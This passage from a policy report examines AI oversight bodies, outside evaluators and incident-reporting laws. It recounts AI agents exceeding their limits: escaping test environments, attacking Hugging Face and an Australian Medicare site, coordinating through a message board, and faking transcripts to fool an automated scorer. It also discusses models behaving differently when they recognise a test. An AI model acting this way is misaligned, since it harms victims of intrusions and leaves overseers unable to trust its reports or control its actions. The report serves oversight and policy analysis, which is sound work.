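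The administration hired and fired one director of CAISI within days, ABC News reports. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, covered the reversal in April. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, then took over and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the outset, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but on 8 November, 111 days after the resignation became public, the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was still filling in.

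The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Officials told it in June to pause them while the government carried out President Trump's executive order on testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reports had not resumed three months after the White House declared the testing framework final. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

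Control has shifted towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. These details come from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, though their accounts agree on the direction of the change.

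A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear officials could alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry.

Congress may write the centre into law. In June, a House committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). Its tasks would include measuring the risks of advanced AI and passing information between companies and federal agencies, according to the office of one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Congresswoman Foushee, 2026).

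The main dispute is about money. The bill authorises $20 million a year, which its other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed authorising $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Cybersecurity Dive describes a broader House bill that would provide $300 million over three years and let the centre pay experts more than the usual government limits. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

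### Expertise and independence

A regulator lacks expertise if it can't work out whether a system is secure. It lacks independence if someone with another interest can change or suppress its conclusions. Both problems leave the public without a useful finding, so they can look alike from outside, but they need different remedies.

CAISSI has too little money for its workload. Better pay and more posts would help, but they would not bring back the public reports, because officials ordered those stopped. Restoring them would take a rule on who decides what to publish and who can dismiss the director. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would protect its findings only if the law settled both questions. A national authority in Europe could have the opposite problem, with a director whom no minister can remove but nobody on the staff who can assess a security test.

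The evidence on CAISSI shows political control over publication more clearly than interference with its results. Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a test result, but outsiders have little chance of finding out while the reports stay unpublished.

Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and some tests use classified information. The centre could still publish the model's name, the date and type of test, and a short conclusion while keeping the methods confidential. A fixed deadline for publishing that summary would make it harder for officials to hold back bad news indefinitely.

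The AI Office isn't independent of politics, because it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. The Commission may therefore have reasons to be lenient with a company regardless of how good its security is. If the Commission published its reasons for closing a case, outsiders would have some way to check whether the decision was based on security.

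### AISI and the question of legal powers

AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. That was initial funding, not an annual budget. ABC News' comparison with CAISI implies that AISI now spends about $80 million a year. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI capabilities and risks. Its senior hires from industry include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

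AISI is not a regulator, and Uuk told Transformer that many AISI staff may be able to focus entirely on advanced models because they have no law to enforce. Comparing headcounts therefore exaggerates how far the AI Office lags behind, since some of its staff do legal work that AISI doesn't do.

The argument for giving AISI legal powers is that developers have the strongest reason to delay voluntary access when it matters most, such as after a worrying test result or while racing a competitor to release a model. Testers who need an invitation to examine the next model may also soften their criticism of the current one. Voluntary terms can change easily, as when the American agency CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect a new administration's priorities.

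The argument against giving AISI enforcement powers is that it might learn less. Engineers may speak frankly to testers who can't punish their employer, and share early models or internal doubts that no law would require them to disclose. If AISI could order a company to hand over documents, the company's lawyers would probably want to review every answer. AISI would also have to hire lawyers and follow formal procedures, and could lose some of the speed that attracts its staff.

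There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model a few months before the Commission could compel access, so the prospect of legal powers did not stop it from cooperating. But this is one case, and Anthropic may have wanted to make a good impression before enforcement began. A better test will be whether developers voluntarily give the AI Office less information than they give AISI, now that the Office has its powers.

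Britain could avoid much of the conflict by separating testing from enforcement. AISI would go on testing by agreement, and another body would have the power to order access if a developer refused. Engineers would have less reason to be guarded with AISI because it would not decide on penalties. The arrangement would work only if both sides knew in advance which findings AISI had to pass on. Companies would treat AISI as the regulator if it passed on everything, but the regulator could miss a serious danger that AISI knew about if nothing was shared.

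### Whether outside experts can fill the gap

The AI Act addresses the shortage mainly through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to help evaluate a model, as Christoph explains. The panel first met in summer 2026, about a year after the duties for general-purpose models began.

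The panel adds more knowledge than working time. If each member gave one day a month, the panel would supply 720 days a year, about as much as three full-time employees. Its knowledge is valuable when the office needs an opinion on an unfamiliar attack, but its time is small compared with the 40 person-years of examinations in the earlier example.

The office can also hire testing firms, which are best suited to tasks with a clear start and finish, such as trying to break out of a test environment or checking a sample of encrypted files. The regulator's own staff must still choose what to test, protect the company's secrets, interpret the results and defend any decision in court. They must also recognise poor work, such as the faulty scans in the payment-card industry, which a regulator without security staff would have accepted.

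Hiring contractors doesn't create new expertise either. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Developers, government institutes and standards committees all want the same people. If the AI Office pays a firm to test a model, that firm may have to turn down work for AISI. Contracting helps most when it brings in people who would not join a government, such as professors who want to keep their university posts.

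Conflicts of interest further reduce the pool of qualified experts. The people who know the latest models best often have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A testing firm that earns most of its income from developers has a reason to avoid a reputation for harsh findings, even if the regulator pays for a particular test. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish declarations of their interests, which reveal existing ties but not hopes of a future job at a developer.

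A ban on anyone with industry experience would exclude many of the people AISI and the AI Office were most pleased to hire. Narrower rules would exclude fewer of them. A regulator could bar experts from cases involving a former employer for two years, require them to sell any shares in AI companies, and make them wait some months before joining a company whose model they had examined. It could also choose and pay the testers itself, and have a second firm test some models without telling either firm about the other. Each of these rules would deter some candidates, so a regulator that adopts them would have to offer better pay or accept having fewer candidates.

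## Checking developers' security claims

A developer might claim that it encrypts every copy of its model weights and that agents under test cannot reach the internet. A regulator, customer or journalist can check such claims in five ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can show about security | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's own document | What the company has promised | Whether the company keeps its promises |
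| Sending a questionnaire | Answers on subjects the company might have skipped, in a form that allows comparison with rivals | Whether the answers are true |
| Testing through the public interface | How often the product obeys hidden instructions or helps with an attack | The state of the servers, weights, staff access and unreleased models |
| Deeper model access | How unreleased models behave, including with safeguards off | Whether the company's networks and alarms work |
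| Inspection inside the company | Access logs, test set-ups, alerts and what staff did about them | Anything outside the agreed scope, and anything nobody recorded |

The ranking is rough, because the best method depends on the claim. For a claim about prompt injection, a few thousand attacks through the public interface may reveal more than a week in the developer's offices, but they would not uncover an unencrypted backup.

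An accurate document can still give readers the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. This example concerns research speed, but a company could leave similar details out of a public claim about security.

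Questionnaires make it harder for developers to avoid awkward subjects. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators as outside testers, and says that testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as launch candidates. The testers could contradict a false answer, but readers can't tell from OpenAI's replies how hard the testers tried to break the model.

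A reviewer's questions to a developer are more useful when the reviewer has seen confidential material. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions about a risk report. METR had also read five passages left out of the report's public version.

Anyone can test a released model without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can also search for leaked keys, strange network traffic or users' accounts of misbehaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) rates the feasibility of detecting an AI system's unexpected outside connections as low from public sources but high with regulatory access. Companies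 hold many of the most revealing traces, such as internal logs.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the month ending on 16 March. About eight weeks after that date, an OpenAI agent made its first known attempt to reach the internet, so even a good assessment can quickly go out of date.

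METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report alone would have given them little basis for that disagreement.

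### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let three outsiders examine how its agents had behaved during the breach: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong forum thread *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

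According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the reviewers had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files to examine, along with 1,300 transcripts. If all three reviewers worked every day, they had 18 working days in total. To read just the messages and files, each would have needed to read about 3,900 a day, or eight a minute for eight hours.

The reviewers relied heavily on AI agents instead, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that they did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this. A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that the method would fail completely if models were scheming together. Using another developer's model and checking a random sample by hand would reduce that risk, though both take time.

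The review still changed the public account of the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours.

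The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI had said they were looking for the test's answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successfully faked passages, all of them small. An inspector who relies on logs therefore needs to know whether the agent could write to them.

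The review covered only part of the incident. The agents' unauthorised activity ran from 8 May to 20 July, but OpenAI defined the main period in scope as 7 to 13 July, so the reviewers concentrated on seven of the 74 days. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The review therefore can't show why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or whether the new barriers work.

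OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The reviewers reported that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also quoted the agents' reasoning at length, which OpenAI's own report hardly did, according to the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company on agreed terms, with access similar to an employee's, so they can start work before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators this kind of access.

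Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's arrangement with METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

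OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The assessors work under different terms. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

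| Term | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (four assessors) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Varies by assessment; Transluce gets a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who are not on an approved list |
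| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it considers them justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affect the conclusions |
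| Delay | METR published its first assessment seven days after finishing work | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Ending the arrangement | Voluntary; no law stops Anthropic from withdrawing access | Pilots of six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation for security. An internal model led the attack on Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce could not have told the public what it found in such a model and would have had to report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

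In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The breach supports this objection, because an outsider who could read staff discussions might have told the leaders handling the July outage about the agents' message board.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against publishing office rumours, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But an employee's account may be the only evidence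 that an alert was ignored.

Anthropic's written terms are better, but the first results show how much a company can still withhold. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For that work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know whether they are relying on evidence they cannot see.

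A review without redactions is not necessarily more open than one with them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had seen far less that the company might want to hide.

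A month before the new terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Giving up the veto answers part of this criticism. Anthropic could still end METR's access, but METR could then tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic.

Neither programme yet does much to check protections against theft. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's long stay at Anthropic dealt with the speed of AI research. Checking a developer's claim that a criminal gang could not copy its model weights would require a different team, with experience of breaking into networks.

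### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Unlike these evaluators, who can investigate whatever looks important, auditors must decide whether a company met stated criteria. METR drew this distinction when people began calling it an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations, and that METR had no right to disclose its findings.

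Auditors of AI security have no agreed criteria to apply. The closest thing to a professional standard is AEF-1, a voluntary document from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. That helps show whether an evaluation was independent, but not whether a developer's defences are good enough.

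Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by developers and report the results publicly. The method would suit security because an auditor can try to disprove a claim such as "no test agent can reach an outside address". Developers that choose their own claims can choose easy ones, so Illinois would need to prescribe a minimum list. It has about 13 months left before 2028, less than the 19 months the European committee needed just to draft its cybersecurity standard.

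There is also no established system in which an official body checks these auditors' competence and can exclude those who do poor work. Without such accreditation, a developer could hire a firm that knows how to inspect paperwork but not how an agent might escape through an internal software service.

An evaluator's independence is hard to define. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it. METR and Transluce accept no payment from developers for evaluations, though they accept free computing. But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant in that position might have to withdraw. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a possible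 buyer has influence over a firm that inspects it.

Somebody will probably have to pay auditors to do compulsory yearly audits. The state could charge developers a fee and assign the auditor itself, but it would need officials who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

The number of auditors may be the tightest limit. METR spent about 27 person-weeks at Anthropic on one subject. If a full security audit takes four times as much work, because it has to cover weights, containment, prompt injection and alert handling, auditing 10 developers every year would take roughly 1,100 person-weeks a year, or 24 full-time auditors.

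That is a large number for a field with so few specialists, though it would be small for an accounting firm. Demand will also rise before Illinois's requirement begins, because the federal accord's signatories must hire auditors by the end of 2026. Consulting firms could add to the supply of auditors, and Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

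### When a model recognises a test

An auditor with full access can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main weaknesses of testing only a finished model. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its joint research with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

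Suppose an agent tries to leave its permitted area in a share *r* of tasks it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *q* of tests, the rate that testers measure is

(1 − *q*) × *r*

With *r* at 1% and *q* at 90%, testers would measure 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. In 30,000 runs, they would see about 30 attempts, which is still 0.1%.

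Training might teach a model to be careful in situations that look like tests, even if the model isn't plotting anything. The effect weakens evidence about containment and prompt injection, where the result depends on the model's behaviour. It doesn't affect checks on whether a company encrypts its backups, which an inspector can carry out without running the model.

Testers can make their tasks more realistic and search the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. A better method is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. Few outsiders see such records, which is a strong argument for inspection inside the company. Developers would also have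 to store the records where the models cannot alter them.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that every outsider with access gives attackers another target, and METR's experience supports that worry. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) says it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

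This is a good reason to keep secrets off evaluators' own computers, but a weaker reason to exclude evaluators. Anthropic gives METR company laptops, and OpenAI provides Transluce with devices and a workspace on its premises. Evaluators who work this way add about as much risk as a few new employees with the same permissions. They rarely need to copy the model weights. To check who can open a file, for example, they need the access log and permission to attempt a login.

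Trade secrets are a harder problem. Anthropic says some information, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one evaluator could learn how two rivals train their models. Separate teams and waiting periods between assignments would reduce the risk of leaks, but they would also require more specialists, who are already scarce.

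Banks let examiners see confidential accounts, and the same arrangement could work for AI if someone other than the developer can read the full report. OpenAI sends Transluce's unredacted findings to a board committee, but that committee is part of OpenAI's governance. A regulator with secure storage would be more independent, and could judge whether a redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment.

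Developers also want time to repair faults before an evaluator publishes them. OpenAI included this among its principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay protects the public when attackers could exploit the flaw. Transluce's policy gives developers advance notice of such vulnerabilities and treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. Publishing a finding that staff ignored an alert gives attackers little help, so the company has no comparable reason to ask for a delay.

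## Collecting reports of incidents and vulnerabilities

Inspectors can examine only a few developers at a time, so regulators learn about most failures from reports. Some reports describe incidents, which are harms or breaches that have already happened, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Others describe vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody could use to cause an incident, such as a bug in the software that separates a test environment from the internet.

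Incidents and vulnerabilities need separate reporting channels because different people have to act on them. The victim and the authorities should learn of an incident within hours or days, while they can still limit the damage. People who find a vulnerability should first tell whoever can fix the product. They normally keep the flaw secret from others until a fix is ready, because a public description would help attackers.

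The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, but it also involved a vulnerability, because a previously unknown software flaw let the agents out of their test environment. That flaw could have endangered any other organisation running the same software.

### Who must report what

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define identically. The EU has several overlapping reporting duties.

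| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
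| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, once their duties begin | Serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
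| NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law | Significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month | National authority or incident response team |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

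The deadlines also start at different moments. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York requires a report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires one only when an incident has definitely happened. A developer in California can therefore investigate for weeks before its 15 days begin. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) also uses the reasonable-belief standard, starting the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form that belief.

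Reports under the state laws can be very short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's form requires the same four. An official would not learn from these items how the agents got out or whether they could do it again.

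### Whether the three state laws covered the Hugging Face breach

Bailey, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, claimed on 27 July that none of the three state laws would have required the breach to be reported. He gave no legal reasoning, but his claim can be checked against the short definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Californian law, lists four kinds.

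| Kind of incident | Deciding condition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | "results in death or bodily injury" | Not met: nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Not met |
| The developer loses control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Not met: control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
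| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

Bailey is therefore right about three of the four. The last one takes more work, and lawyers have read it differently from journalists.

California's AI law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was designed to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment. Their reading fits the law's wording better than that of KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exclusion is also irrelevant to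 the agents' first attempts to get online, which happened in training.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI. The outside review published in August largely answered that question. It found that the agents had faked parts of the transcripts that they expected an automated scorer to check for cheating, so they were apparently trying to defeat a form of monitoring.

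The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. The law's definition includes an unsupervised cyberattack by a model and a model's escape from its developer's control, and both happened. But the risk must be of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, and the incident must demonstrate that this risk has materially increased. A developer could argue that copying four code repositories doesn't demonstrate such an increase, while a critic could reply that an early warning would look like hundreds of agents using unknown software flaws to attack a company together.

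California officials have sided with Bailey, though no court has ruled on the point. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so the evidence of faked logs was not yet public. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

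Bailey's conclusion is probably correct, although it is less certain than he suggests. It should also hold in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. New York may be able to clarify the definition sooner because its new office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. California's office can make rules only to accept federal reporting schemes in place of its own.

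Arnold and Llerena object that this condition in the law requires developers to know whether an escape demonstrates greater catastrophic risk before they report it. Developers can't know this without investigating, and officials want the reports partly to prompt an investigation. Each developer also makes this judgement alone, and nobody outside the company sees the cases it decides not to report.

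The state laws are even weaker on theft of model weights. They would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, because the theft itself would be unlikely to injure anyone. By the time the stolen model had hurt somebody, it would probably be too late to trace the thieves.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour or the theft of its weights could have counted as an incident even if no one was injured. But it too required a demonstrable increase in the risk of mass harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar defence.

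### The EU definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets no monetary threshold like California's $1 billion, so a much smaller event can qualify. Even so, the Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly qualify. Nobody was hurt, and copying code repositories probably doesn't count as serious harm to property. There is a better argument that the breach infringed fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they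 had reached the personal data of people in Europe, the argument for reporting would be much stronger.

The code of practice is clearer, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and listing cyberattacks and the copying of model weights as examples. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, which almost certainly counts as a serious breach. OpenAI has signed the code and realised around 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so an initial report would have been due by about 25 July. The doubts about whether the Act covers OpenAI's internal model matter less here, because the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

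OpenAI's one reasonable objection would be that a cyberattack counts as a serious incident only if it also causes one of the four harms. The code explains how to meet the Act's duty, and that duty concerns serious incidents as the Act defines them. The Commission could settle the question with a page of guidance, and it would be worth doing so before the next breach.

The EU's general cybersecurity laws would not have helped much. NIS2 requires the organisation whose services are affected to report an incident, so it might have applied to Hugging Face, if the company is in a covered sector, but not to OpenAI as the source of the attack. Victims also cannot report an attack until they notice it. Hugging Face noticed within days, but an Australian government agency took almost three months to notice a similar intrusion.

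### Ninety-eight days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australian health spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 24 September, 98 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened in between from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

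The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

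| Date | Days since the intrusion | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | 0 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| By 12 August | 55 | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare; nobody there read the email that day |
| 11 September | 85 | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff |
| 15 September | 89 | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
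| About 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator |
| 24 September | 98 | The public |

The delay consisted of 55 days before OpenAI is known to have recorded the intrusion, 29 days in which OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not, and 14 days between the email and the prime minister's announcement.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the middle part. If a 72-hour rule had covered the intrusion and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due 14 days before OpenAI made it. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 55 days, when the evidence was in OpenAI's records. Better monitoring would have saved more time than any deadline, because OpenAI found the evidence only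 through a search of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face breach.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before it briefed the Australian agencies in detail, but conceded that it should have passed on its early findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Waiting for a full account is natural, since early findings are often wrong. Laws such as NIS2 address this by requiring a brief warning first and the details later.

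The Australian government is responsible for the last 14 days, but OpenAI's choice of channel added to the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff then spent several days testing whether the flaw was real, as is normal for a vulnerability report, although an intruder had already used it. If OpenAI had reported the same facts to the national cybersecurity agency as an incident, somebody might have started by asking what the agent had taken. OpenAI's email offered a briefing, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

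None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim. Developers report to state agencies, which could pass the reports on to the federal government but have no duty to warn a victim such as a health agency in Canberra. A direct call to the hacked organisation's security team would help it more than a report to a state agency.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

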